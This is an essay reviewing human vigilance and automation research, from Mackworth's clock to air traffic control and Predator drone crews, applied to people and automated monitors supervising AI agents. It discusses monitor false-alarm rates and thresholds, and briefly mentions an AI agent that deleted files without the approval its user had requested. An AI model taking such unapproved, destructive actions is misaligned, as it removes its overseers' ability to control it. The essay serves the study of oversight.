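Targets in laboratory experiments are usually more common than the failures that worry people who run AI agents. *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* compared rates of 10, 15 and 20 percent in 56 people and found a robust decline in detection. Even Mackworth's signals were 60 to 100 times as common as one in 10,000 movements. At one movement a second, signals that rare would be nearly three hours apart on average, longer than his longest session. Experimenters avoid such low rates because they can't calculate a detection percentage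 without signals to detect.

### How many alarms are real

Most people who oversee AI agents will look only at the actions that an automated check has flagged. When harmful actions are rare, this causes trouble too, because false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is harmful, and that the check catches 90 percent of harmful actions and flags 1 percent of harmless ones. In a million actions, it would flag 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only about one in 112 of those 10,089 alarms would be real.

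| Automated check | Alarms per million actions | Real alarms | Share that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catches 90% of harmful actions, flags 1% of harmless ones | 10,089 | 90 | 1 in 112 |
| Catches all harmful actions, flags 1% of harmless ones | 10,099 | 100 | 1 in 101 |
| Catches 90%, flags 0.1% | 1,090 | 90 | 1 in 12 |
| Catches 90%, flags 0.01% | 190 | 90 | About 1 in 2 |

Detecting every harmful action would barely raise the chance that an alarm is real, but cutting false alarms tenfold would raise it about ninefold. The check is still reasonably good, since nearly half of its alarms would be real if one action in 100 were harmful.

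A reviewer who dismissed every alarm would be right 99 percent of the time. If she investigates every alarm, there is still a 41 percent chance that her first hundred will all be false. At two minutes each, the 10,089 alarms would take her about 336 hours, or nearly four hours for every harmful action she found. Unless many others share the work, a queue will form, and the time an alarm spends in it is part of her response time.

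An operator who gets many false alarms is likely to raise her own criterion, so that she needs more than an alarm to act. In a 2010 case that See lists, nurses at Massachusetts General Hospital "tuned out" alarms for 20 minutes while a heart patient's pulse slowed and stopped. Still, a high false-alarm rate doesn't always make people worse at their jobs. Gawron cites a study of automated traffic-incident detection in which operators did better with a system that had many false alarms but also caught many incidents quickly. They may have had time to check the false alarms, which depends on how many alarms there are as well as on what share of them are false.

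### Do real watchers behave like volunteers?

Critics have long complained that no real job resembles Mackworth's clock. Laboratory tasks typically use one simple display and one kind of faint, brief signal, and participants get little practice. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies and judged that almost all of them described important experimental conditions inadequately. For signals that don't require the eye to follow movement, he found that the decline in detection was small and essentially complete in about 35 minutes.

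In Adams's experiment, changes to aircraft symbols stayed visible for 20 seconds, longer than a wartime radar blip. People still detected virtually all of the changes after three hours, though they responded more slowly. Adams judged the decline in performance "probably of little practical consequence" for most systems.

Researchers have replied by studying people who watch for a living, or by giving them realistic equipment. In a review of several such studies, See finds no significant departure from the laboratory results. In one, researchers added simulated aircraft to the live picture that North American air-defence operators were watching. In another, 42 working camera operators searched 90 minutes of footage from diamond-processing plants. About 23 percent lost concentration in the first half-hour, 60 percent in the second and 50 percent in the third. Thirty ship's officers spent eight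 days in a bridge simulator, and they reacted more slowly and had more lapses at the end of each four-hour watch than at the beginning.

These studies support the critics more than See acknowledges. The air-defence operators showed no overall effect of time on watch, and declined only on the midnight shift, when they may have been sleepy. The ship's officers took a separate vigilance test before and after each watch, so their slower reactions on that test don't show that they missed any ships. A study for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, reported that 52 people monitoring a simulated air traffic display for two hours took longer to detect signals as the session went on. The evidence from realistic tasks is stronger for slower responses and wandering attention than for a steep fall in what people eventually notice.

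An AI agent's log is more like Adams's display than a radar screen, because a worrying command stays in the log until somebody reads it. A tired supervisor will probably notice such a command late more often than she misses it. A delay of a few seconds matters little unless the harm happens as fast as the coding agent's file deletions.

### What carries over to software

An automated monitor is software, often an AI model, that reads an agent's actions and flags or blocks some of them. The false-alarm arithmetic is the same as for a human monitor, because it depends only on how rare harm is and how often the monitor is wrong. The trade-off between hits and false alarms is also the same, since lowering the monitor's threshold catches more harmful actions but flags more harmless ones. Only a monitor that is better at telling the two apart can catch more harmful actions while flagging fewer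 harmless ones.

Human watchers' fatigue doesn't carry over to automated monitors. A program that checks each action separately, with the same settings, checks the ten-thousandth as well as the first. An AI model that has to keep a whole session in view might still get worse as the session grows, much as Yue's agent may have lost her instruction during compaction. But the cause would be missing text rather than tiredness, so a fresh copy given the right text might help.

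Software also does not become discouraged by false alarms, but the people who run it may, and they can change its threshold. If a team tires of 10,000 alarms and raises the threshold until there are 100, it shifts its criterion as a bored radar operator does, except that the new setting applies to every action the monitor reads from then on.

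## Laboratory experiments on reliance and on losing control

Mackworth's volunteers had never controlled the pointer they watched, but many people who supervise automation once did its job by hand and may have to take over again when it fails. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation makes it harder for them to watch the machine and to take over from it.

### Bainbridge's ironies

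Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London who wrote mainly about industrial plants. Her paper is an argument and reports no experiment. It starts with designers who think people are unreliable. They automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, which often means watching for faults and dealing with them.

Dealing with a fault takes skill, and skill fades without practice. Bainbridge describes experienced operators who can change a plant's output in a few moves so that it settles smoothly at the new level, while beginners make it swing above and below the target. An expert who has spent a long time only watching may have become a beginner again. When she takes over, she will struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from her own clumsy correction. She takes over only when something has gone wrong,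 which is when the job needs more skill than usual.

The monitor also lacks current knowledge of what the system is doing. According to Bainbridge, operators who are in control remember the predictions and decisions they have already made about the plant, which are more useful than raw readings. This knowledge takes time to build up, so some manual operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn what the plant was doing. A monitor who has to act at once can't do that. In the model of a late stop, if the mean time to harm is ten minutes, spending 15 minutes catching up would lose nearly 80 percent of what an instant stop could save.

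Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge says that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour, which is a stronger claim than the later evidence supports. Her main objection to human monitoring applies even when the operator is alert. A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, and then asks a person to check its decisions. The operator can't follow each decision as the computer makes it, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. The computer may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Making the operator keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

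Bainbridge adds that manual operators notice when something is wrong with the readings they use for control, but may be no better than people who only monitor at noticing changes in other readings. If so, control improves monitoring only of the readings operators use, because it gives them a reason to look at those.

She wanted an automatic response to failures that unfold within seconds. If nobody could build a reliable one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. For slower failures, she suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend heavily on technology. It found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

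### Automation that usually works

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that reliance on automation makes people miss its failures. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel, while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. The share it caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

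After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that the constant reliability had made people complacent. Some of the constant routines performed poorly throughout, so people may have been responding to consistency as much as to good performance.

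When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. Poor detection therefore seems to come from monitoring a predictable system while doing other work. A programmer who starts a coding agent and goes back to her own work is in that position.

### Whether it can be rational to look away

Missing a failure doesn't by itself show that an operator was complacent. Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators divide their attention, was among those who argued that it can be rational to check a reliable system only rarely. Each check takes time away from something else, and even a person who checks exactly as often as she should will miss what happens between checks.

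A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose a supervisor checks an agent at regular intervals, and a failure goes on causing losses until her next check. Frequent checks cost her time, while infrequent ones let failures run for longer. The total cost is lowest when:

interval between checks = √(2 × cost of a check / (failure rate × loss per hour))

Suppose each check costs $1 of a supervisor's time, and a failure costs $200 an hour until she notices it. If the agent fails once in 100 hours, she should check once an hour. If it fails once in 1,000 hours, she should check about every three hours and ten minutes. In the first case, an experimenter who counted a failure as missed unless she noticed it within ten minutes would record her as missing five failures in six, even though she checked as often as she should.

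*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this kind of reasoning to a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and compares people's behaviour in earlier experiments with the way that has the lowest penalty. In that simulation, unlike in the example above, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, so what counts as rational depends on how penalties arise in a particular task. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it in a way that carried a higher penalty, which is evidence that they weren't checking optimally. But they became more efficient over time, and they should have become less efficient if growing trust had made them complacent.

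To settle the dispute, experimenters would have to record how often people look, as well as what they miss, and compare that rate with the best one for the task. They would also have to ask people how often they expect the system to fail, to learn whether those who check too rarely underestimate the failure rate and need better information, or know the rate and still check too little. Raising the penalty for a missed failure halfway through would be a good test, because a person who is weighing the penalty against the effort of checking should start looking more often. It would also help to know whether people looked straight at a failure and didn't react, since a sensible checking schedule can't explain that.

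Even a perfectly rational person can rely on the wrong failure rate. Yue's trust in her agent, based on how it handled a toy inbox, may have been reasonable for a small inbox but too high for her real one, if the real inbox's size caused the failure.

### Recovery when the automation fails

A supervisor who notices a failure still has to work out what to do. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied this with a navigation task taken over by an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions. When the expert system failed, people made decisions more slowly where they had low situation awareness, meaning a poor understanding of what was happening around them and what was likely to happen next.

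How much awareness people lost depended on how much control they kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from active to passive processing of information. A person who works out a route learns more about it than one who reads a route that a program chose.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* divides a task into four functions: monitoring displays, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. Thirty people performed a simulated control task in which a computer took over different combinations of these functions. While the automation worked, people benefited most from having the computer carry out the actions. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. This makes it hard to choose how much to automate, because the drawback doesn't appear in everyday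 use, when people see the benefit.

The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) ranks the automation of decisions on a ten-level scale. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it acts on its own and ignores the human. At level 5 it carries out a suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto it, and at level 7 the computer acts first and then tells the human. Yue asked her agent for something like level 5, where she would have had to consider each suggestion before anything happened, but got something closer to level 7, where the commands ran whether or not she read them.

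### Controllers who could no longer control

In the 1990s, US aviation planners were considering a scheme called Free Flight. Pilots would choose their routes more freely and, in the scheme's most advanced form, keep their aircraft apart themselves. Air traffic controllers, who normally do this by giving pilots instructions, would mostly monitor. To learn how this would affect controllers, researchers had the same people oversee simulated traffic with and without control over it.

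Metzger and Parasuraman (2001), in *The Role of the Air Traffic Controller in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested how well 18 controllers spotted conflicts, which are pairs of aircraft on course to come too close together. The details here come from *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, a summary of the experiment that counts 14 controllers instead of 18. In the active condition, controllers looked for conflicts and resolved them by instructing the pilots. In the passive condition, they only clicked a button to report a conflict. Both conditions included moderate traffic, with an average of 11 aircraft, and heavy traffic, with an average of 17. The experimenters used the same traffic patterns in both conditions but rotated the routes and changed the names.

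Controllers flagged conflicts an average of 251 seconds ahead when they had control and 197 seconds ahead when they were only monitoring. The difference came from heavy traffic, where they took almost two minutes longer when monitoring. In moderate traffic, monitoring did not delay them. Having control made no significant difference to how many conflicts they missed, which was about 15 percent in moderate traffic and 65 percent in heavy traffic.

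In the model of a late stop, responding in three minutes instead of one reduces the watcher's savings from about $65 to $53 a run. A monitor in a real control room would also need time to contact somebody who could act.

The monitors seem to have lost track of the traffic when it was heavy. Another possibility is that they saw the conflicts as early as the controllers did but waited to report them. A controller who has to separate two aircraft has a reason to start early, while someone who only clicks a button can wait until she is sure. In signal detection terms, the monitors would have had the same sensitivity but a stricter criterion. But in that case they should have been late in moderate traffic too, and they weren't.

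Willems and Truitt (1999), in *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, tested that idea more directly in a study for the FAA. They measured what 16 working controllers from 12 US centres knew about the traffic in four half-hour scenarios. Each controller controlled the traffic as usual in two scenarios. In the other two, the controller watched a recording of traffic that an expert had controlled, and couldn't talk to the pilots or change anything. One scenario of each kind was busy, with a new aircraft about every minute, and the other was quieter, with one about every two minutes.

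Roughly every five minutes, an experimenter phoned the controller with a question, such as which of two aircraft was higher. The answers to questions about the present were on the radar screen, so the time she took to answer measured how quickly she could find information rather than how much she had memorised. In the busy monitored scenario, controllers took about twice as long to answer these questions as in any of the other three scenarios. Monitoring made no difference to answer times in quieter traffic, or for questions about what would happen next.

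Overwork doesn't explain why the monitors were slow. They rated their workload as lower than when they had control, and in busy traffic they picked up the phone faster. They also remembered less. When asked after each scenario to match aircraft labels to positions on the screen, they got fewer right than when they had been in control, in both busy and quieter traffic.

But when Willems and Truitt asked controllers to rate their own situation awareness, the ratings did not differ significantly between controlling and monitoring. A monitor who doesn't realise she has lost track of the traffic is unlikely to ask for help, and her manager won't find out by asking her whether she is keeping up.

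Her eye movements might not reveal it either. Controllers glanced about as often, and for about as long, whether or not they had control, although in busy traffic their eyes moved between objects in a more predictable order when they were monitoring. Willems and Truitt suspect that controllers looked for what their plans required when they had control, but let the display guide their eyes when they were monitoring. This complicates the dispute over complacency, because an experimenter who only counted glances would have concluded that they checked the traffic just as well without control.

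Willems and Truitt suggest that monitors may have had little motive to plan, since they knew that pilots would follow their plans only by chance. They also cite earlier experiments in which people remembered what they had done themselves better than what others had done for them. However, they acknowledge several studies from 1993 and 1994 that seem to contradict this. Researchers took away the paper strips on which controllers record each flight, and found that having less to do could maintain or even improve controllers' thinking. Losing some paperwork is a much smaller change than losing control of the aircraft, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict.

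The statistics in the FAA study make its main result look firmer than it is. Each scenario had only three questions about present traffic, so one awkward question could have made a large difference. Willems and Truitt also seem to have analysed the 48 answers in each condition as if they came from 48 people rather than 16. Their result is more convincing alongside Metzger and Parasuraman's, because both experiments found, using quite different measures, that monitoring was worst in heavy traffic.

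### Removing the watching instead

NASA later tried the opposite arrangement, in which software monitored the traffic and people kept the power to act. In a May 2015 experiment, eight retired controllers with an average of about 25 years' experience sometimes detected and resolved conflicts themselves, as controllers normally do. At other times, their radar screens showed no aircraft until the software detected a conflict. The traffic then appeared, with the two conflicting aircraft highlighted, and the controller had to resolve the conflict.

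*Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task* (Mercer, Gomez and colleagues) combined runs of 20 and 60 minutes and found that controllers more often resolved a conflict within 30 seconds if they had detected it themselves. *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?* (Mercer, Gabets and colleagues) analysed only the 60-minute runs and found almost no such advantage.

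| Measure | Software detected the conflict | Controller detected the conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resolved within 30 seconds, all runs | 49% | 59% |
| Resolved within 30 seconds, 60-minute runs | 51% | 53% |
| Average time to resolve, 60-minute runs | 45 seconds | 68 seconds |
| Awareness questions answered correctly, 60-minute runs | 72% | 76% |
| Average time to answer them, 60-minute runs | 7.1 seconds | 6.1 seconds |

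In the longer runs, controllers were faster on average when the software did the detecting, although with eight people this difference could easily be due to chance. They answered awareness questions with about the same accuracy in both conditions, and took only about a second longer when the software was detecting, even though their screens had been blank for part of the time.

The resolution times are hard to interpret. When controllers detected a conflict themselves, the clock started only when they pressed a key to report it, and some may have pressed it late. Controllers also sometimes delayed an instruction so that it would fit into a larger plan. When the software detected conflicts, the traffic reappeared with overlapping labels that controllers may have had to tidy before they could act.

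A more useful measure is how much time was left before the aircraft would have come too close. Controllers issued very few resolutions with less than 200 seconds left when the software detected conflicts, but many when they had to detect conflicts themselves. Some of those late resolutions were deliberate, but early detection by the software gave controllers more time to act. In this experiment, people who had stopped watching could still step in effectively, as long as something else alerted them and they had the means to act.

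### Having control and using it

In both experiments that took control away, the active controllers had the power to act and used it constantly. No group was in the position of a supervisor with a stop button, who has a working override but seldom needs it. The experiments therefore can't separate the effect of lacking power from the effect of having nothing to do.

The active controllers may have stayed aware because they were constantly giving instructions, or because they knew their plans could make a difference. A stop button that nobody presses might keep a supervisor alert if the second reason is right, but not if the first is. Endsley and Kiris's explanation, passive processing, favours the first, and Willems and Truitt's suggestion about motive favours the second. An experimenter could test this by adding a third group who watch the same traffic with a working override. If they were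 as aware as the active controllers, the power to intervene would be enough on its own to keep supervisors alert. If they were only as aware as the monitors, supervisors would also need regular decisions to make.

Until somebody runs that experiment, the evidence supports only the claim that taking people out of active control can make them worse at watching, at least when there is a lot to watch. The effect appeared in qualified controllers doing a version of their own job, which makes it more persuasive than a result from students. Each controller also served as her own comparison, so differences in ability between people don't explain it. But samples of 16 or 18 are too small to estimate the effect's size reliably.

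The sessions were also short, and the monitoring role was new to most participants. Controllers might learn to monitor better over several months, a possibility that Metzger and Parasuraman raised themselves, according to the summary of their experiment. But over the same months, the vigilance decrement would return on every shift and the controllers' skills would start to fade, as Bainbridge warned. A half-hour session with people who controlled traffic the week before can't measure that loss of skill, so it isn't clear whether the experiments overestimate or underestimate the long-run harm.

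No lives were at risk if a participant missed a conflict. Real danger might make a monitor concentrate harder, but it would do the same for a controller, so the difference between them might remain.

Applying these results to AI also assumes that handing control to a machine affects people the same way as handing it to pilots. The National Research Council thought the two might have equivalent implications for the design of a controller's workstation, but neither experiment tested this. A controller knows what pilots are trying to do and roughly how they behave when something goes wrong. Someone supervising an AI agent often knows neither, and may lose track of what the agent is doing even sooner.

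## Studies of drone crews

Drone crews often have working controls but little reason to use them, a situation that neither air traffic experiment included. Other people watch the same video without any controls.

### Who watches and who can act

The Predator, an armed drone that the US Air Force flew over Iraq and Afghanistan, needed a pilot and a sensor operator, who aimed its cameras. Both usually sat in a control station in the United States. Analysts at other bases watched the same video, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). Some of these analysts, whom crews called screeners, typed what they saw into a chat room, and a mission coordinator who worked with the pilot read their messages aloud. An air controller posted with or near the troops connected the drone crew to the ground commander.

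The pilot and sensor operator controlled the aircraft and its cameras, but they needed the air controller's clearance to fire when supporting troops. The screeners controlled neither the aircraft nor its weapons. They monitored and advised, and their advice reached the ground commander only if the drone crew and then the air controller passed it on.

### Four hours with almost nothing to do

The best-known experiment on bored drone operators comes from Mary Cummings's laboratory at MIT. *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) reports a four-hour simulation in which people had to respond every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), a thesis that Cummings supervised, gives a more detailed account of what is almost certainly the same experiment.

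Hart tested 39 people in groups of three. Software failures spoiled the data from nine of them, which left 11 women and 19 men with an average age of 23. Each person supervised four unmanned vehicles that searched a map for targets and largely steered themselves. The participant could add search areas, and had to label each target as hostile, friendly or unknown and approve every missile launch. At the set interval, the software also proposed a new schedule for the vehicles. Hart made the job as dull as she could. There were only four targets, one became findable each hour, and a vehicle took almost an hour to cross the map. Participants had a second screen with internet access, their phones and books, snacks, and each other's company.

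The simulation needed human input 5 percent of the time, or 12 minutes in four hours, but most people kept themselves busy for 11 percent of it, or 26 minutes, according to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*.

The researchers filmed the participants and sorted their attention into three states. People were "directed" when they watched or used the simulation, "divided" when they did something else while watching, such as eating, and "distracted" when they paid it no attention. *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, by Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, quotes figures from Hart's thesis showing that participants were distracted about 44 percent of the time and directed 34 percent, which leaves about 22 percent for divided attention. Hart had expected them to spend most of their time multitasking. Directed attention fell over the session.

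Whether people became faster or slower is less clear. According to the 2013 abstract, reaction times to the system's events "generally decreased across the 4 h". Read literally, this means people responded faster, which is the opposite of a vigilance decrement. But the same sentence adds that their ability to maintain directed attention decreased too, so a reader who expects both to get worse could easily think people slowed down. The abstract gives no times or statistical tests to settle the question. The literal reading is plausible, since people may well have become quicker with practice, but it is weak evidence against the many experiments that found slowing.

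### Distracted people with good scores

Some distracted participants did well. Mastracchio and colleagues report that the second-best performer scored only 1 percent below the best, despite being distracted for almost a third of the session. He periodically switched his attention back to the simulation. Mkrtchyan and colleagues put his distraction at about 45 percent and the top performer's at 10 percent. The 45 percent figure fits better with another statement in the 2013 abstract, that four of the top five performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. If the top performer was distracted for only 10 percent of the time, the other four, including the second-best, must all have been distracted for more than a third.

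Hart found that more directed attention predicted better performance across the group, especially at tracking targets, and the person with the highest score also paid the most attention. A few distracted people still scored well, which MIT News took to mean that a little distraction improves performance. The experiment doesn't show that, because nobody assigned some participants to be distracted and others to concentrate. Those scores show only that some people can perform well despite being distracted.

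Distraction also did little harm because the simulator automated much of the monitoring. A window opened when a vehicle found a target or a missile was ready to launch, and the chat box chimed and flashed until the operator clicked on it. A participant could read a magazine and look up when an alert appeared. Her task was to respond to these alerts and improve the search, and she did not have to catch faults that the software had failed to report.

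Supervising an AI agent that stops and asks for approval is a similar job, and a person may be able to do it reasonably well while partly occupied with something else. Yue's agent deleted things without asking, so a supervisor who looked up from a magazine only when the agent alerted her would have learned about the deletions much later than Yue did.

The volunteers could redirect their vehicles and withhold approval for a launch, yet they ignored the screen for nearly half the session. Having the power to act is not enough to keep people attentive when they have little to do. The study had no group without controls, so it is unknown whether powerless watchers would have done worse. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) describes a disagreement about how much agency matters. Peter Hancock attributes the vigilance decrement to laboratory displays that bore people and deprive them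 of agency, while Joel Warm thought automation makes a decrement more likely however good the display is. The MIT participants had some agency and still lost attention, which fits Warm's view slightly better.

### Chimes that called people back

If good performers switched their attention in cycles, a designer might try to make everyone do so. Mkrtchyan and colleagues tested this with nine MIT students, who each completed two four-hour sessions on different days. In one session, they heard doorbell-like chimes through headphones. The chimes followed a preset schedule, more frequent at some times than at others, regardless of what the vehicles were doing.

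The chimes made no significant difference to performance or to how people divided their attention. Average scores were, if anything, lower with them. Some students said the chimes were confusing because they didn't understand why the system prompted them to pay attention when they were already using it.

These students were directed 64 percent of the time and distracted only 12 percent, even though the task required input for just 2.1 percent of the session, or about five minutes. They scored low on a questionnaire about proneness to boredom, and they earned $400 for two sessions, while Hart's participants had earned $125 for one. The two samples did nearly the same task but were distracted 12 percent and 44 percent of the time, so neither figure is a good guide to how attentive supervisors will be in general.

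Mkrtchyan and colleagues nevertheless suggest, based on one man's results, that alerts can help distracted operators. He was the least attentive of the nine, and the only one whose attention rose and fell with the number of chimes. He scored above the group's average with chimes and below it without them. But his own score was lower with chimes than without, so he beat the average partly because the others did worse. The session with chimes was also his first, so lack of practice may have lowered his score. The experiment gives a reason to test alerts on people who struggle to concentrate, but it doesn't show that alerts work for them.

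### Tired crews

Real drone crews work longer hours than these volunteers did, work at night as well as by day, and operate live missiles. In *Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations*, Thompson, Lopez and colleagues (2006) studied a Predator squadron at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada that was flying missions over Iraq and Afghanistan. Thirty people volunteered and 28 finished: 12 pilots, 13 sensor operators and three intelligence staff.

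Crew members took a ten-minute test before and after a shift, pressing a button whenever numbers appeared in a small window. After the shift, their reactions were 10.9 percent slower on average, and the slowest tenth of their reactions were 17.8 percent slower. The decline was worst on the night shift. Such reactions take roughly a quarter of a second, so the average delay was about three hundredths of a second, which wouldn't matter to someone deciding whether a truck is hostile. The number of long lapses did not rise significantly. The study did not measure whether crews missed things on the video, so the result is better evidence of tiredness than of missed events.

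Two-thirds of the participants rated their boredom as moderate or worse. Those who scored higher on a separate boredom questionnaire tended to react more slowly both before and after the shift, but they didn't slow down more than the others during it. Boredom therefore doesn't explain why people got slower during a shift.

Of the 12 pilots, 92 percent reported at least moderate boredom, against 62 percent of the 13 sensor operators. One might expect the opposite if control over the aircraft kept people interested, but with groups this small the difference could easily be chance. Pilots also changed shifts more often and tended to fly more hours because the squadron was short of them, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of control.

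The squadron then changed its schedule. Pilots rotated between shifts monthly instead of weekly, and crews worked six days followed by three off. *A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue* (Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues, 2008) reports an anonymous online survey from December 2006 that tested whether this had helped. It drew 114 replies, and the analysis covers 66 pilots and sensor operators. Fatigue had not fallen. About 40 percent of the 66 reported a moderate or high chance of dozing off in the control station during a very boring period.

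That figure reflects whether people thought they might fall asleep, not how often they had. The question was also new, and nobody had validated it. The squadron's leaders had emailed everyone, but the study gives no response rate, so we can't tell whether tired people were more likely to reply.

Tvaryanas and colleagues blame understaffing more than the shift pattern. The squadron had 6.8 crews for each control station, when the Air Force required 12. The researchers simulated four schedules on a computer, and none did better than the squadron's existing one. Crews of the E-3 Sentry, a radar aircraft, also watch screens for long periods, but in the 2005 study only 7 percent of them met survey criteria for a sleep disorder caused by shift work, against 54 percent of the Predator group. Screen-watching alone therefore can't account for the Predator crews' exhaustion. A company that plans to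 have people supervise AI agents around the clock should expect some of the same trouble from rotating shifts, however good its displays are.

### Seeing harm and being unable to prevent it

Watching without the power to act may also hurt the watcher. Someone who sees an attack coming and can't stop it might feel helpless or guilty, or might find the attack easier to watch because the decision wasn't hers. The surveys of Predator crews give little evidence about which reaction is more common.

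In both squadron studies, Predator crews scored higher for emotional exhaustion than the radar crews. Thompson and colleagues also found more depression, anger and anxiety in the Predator crews than in a comparison group of rested pilots. But these crews were short of sleep, and two-thirds of those in the later survey said their schedule left too little time for their spouse or partner. Either problem could produce the same scores. None of the 51 questions in that survey was about what people had seen on their screens or whether they could have prevented it.

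Larger surveys of the same kind would not necessarily help, because hours, shift work and exposure to killing all increased together as demand for drone missions grew, and any of them could explain a rise in distress. A better study would compare people who watched the same strike but had different powers to affect it, and would question them again months later. Powerless overseers saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a simulated drone crash, which suggests that powerlessness might protect some watchers from guilt, although nobody died in that crash. The claim that powerlessness itself harms watchers is plausible, but these studies provide very weak evidence for it.

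### The Uruzgan strike

On 21 February 2010, US helicopters attacked three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. The attack killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), the official summary of an inquiry by Major General Timothy McHale. A Predator crew at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada had followed the vehicles for hours, reporting to the air controller of a special forces team in the village of Khod. The team's commander believed that the vehicles were bringing insurgents to attack him.

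Screeners at Hurlburt Field in Florida were watching the same video. Geographical Imaginations' essay *Under Afghan Skies (3)* quotes extensively from the investigation's interviews and transcripts, so readers can follow some of the screeners' messages.

| Time | What the screeners reported | What the drone crew told the air controller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5:34 AM | A possible weapon on a man in the pickup | A possible weapon, "possible rifle" |
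| 5:36 to 5:38 | One child near a vehicle, then two | Two "possible children" |
| About 7:10 | The vehicles were leaving the area and were too far from US forces to be outflanking them | Nothing |
| After 7:30 | 21 military-age men, no women, two possible children | The same, plus the crew's own guess that the children were in their early teens |

(The sergeant who read the chat messages into the record later maintained that every identification before the strike had been only "possible", but the messages he read out about children did not contain that word.)

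The screeners were right about the children and the vehicles' direction, but they missed the women. Their commander had sensibly assigned extra people, but that couldn't improve the video quality. A military lawyer who watched the video in Kandahar called its resolution fairly poor.

The drone crew had the same picture and interpreted nearly everything in it as hostile. When the passengers stopped to pray at dawn, the sensor operator took it as a sign they were Taliban. When the passengers got out without rifles, the crew supposed the rifles were still in the vehicles. The pilot later said that assuming the vehicles might still attack was the "most conservative call", because it protected the troops. He was weighing a missed attack more heavily than a false alarm, as an observer in signal detection theory might. That weighting may be reasonable for deciding whether to keep watching a convoy,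 but it is dangerous when a false alarm leads to an airstrike.

Other watchers misread the video too. The vehicles moved away from Khod, from a distance of about 5.5 km when the crew first saw them to about 15 km when the helicopters fired. A colonel at Bagram Air Field who pressed for a strike told investigators that they had been approaching it. He admitted that he had missed an icon on the video that showed their direction.

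At 7:08, the air controller told the Predator pilot that the vehicles were either trying to outflank his team or heading west to avoid contact. About two minutes later, the screeners concluded that the vehicles were leaving. They sent the crew two messages, and the mission coordinator replied that it was too soon to tell. The air controller never received the screeners' conclusion. At 7:19, the coordinator suggested to his crew that the vehicles might have given up, but he didn't mention that the screeners thought so.

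The screeners had no direct line to the air controller and couldn't hear what the crew was telling him, so they couldn't know that the crew hadn't passed on their assessment. One of them complained to the investigators that the crew had been quick to disregard their assessments. According to the official summary, too, drone personnel "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was not an attacking force.

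A direct line from the screeners to the ground commander might have been enough to correct this. The commander had waited for hours before acting, and his air controller still had an open mind at 7:08. But the commander knew that children might be present and acted anyway, so hearing the screeners' view might not have changed his decision.

The ground commander decided whether to strike. The special forces headquarters in Kandahar could have overruled him, but for most of the night it was run by a captain three weeks into the post. The captain had more power than the screeners but, like them, had no effect on the outcome. He had the drone's video on a large screen and decided not to wake anyone more senior. "I just monitored and saw what happened," he told the investigators.

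After 8:00, the headquarters began to get things right. The military lawyer saw no hostile act on the video and advised against an airstrike. His superiors agreed to send different helicopters to stop the vehicles and search them. But the ground commander didn't know about this plan, and the officers in Kandahar didn't realise he was about to attack. He said he had reported his intention between 8:20 and 8:30, but the transcripts of his reports available to the investigators ended at 6:50. The officer then on duty in Kandahar told them he and his colleagues would have stopped the strike if they had known. To reach the ground commander, they would have had to type a message to the drone crew, who would have radioed the air controller to have the commander switch on his satellite phone.

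The screeners would have had plenty of time to order a pause if they had been able to, so these failures had little to do with reaction times. The commander decided to attack more than an hour after their assessment at 7:10 and nearly three hours after their first report of a child. It is less certain that they would have ordered a pause, because they had also reported weapons and 21 men of military age. They would have needed less confidence to delay the strike until somebody had answered their objection than to forbid it.

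The testimony needs some caution because six officers received reprimands or admonishments and the witnesses had reason to defend themselves. The timestamps in the chat and radio transcripts are firmer evidence than anyone's later account of what they would have done. One incident can't show how often crews ignore screeners.

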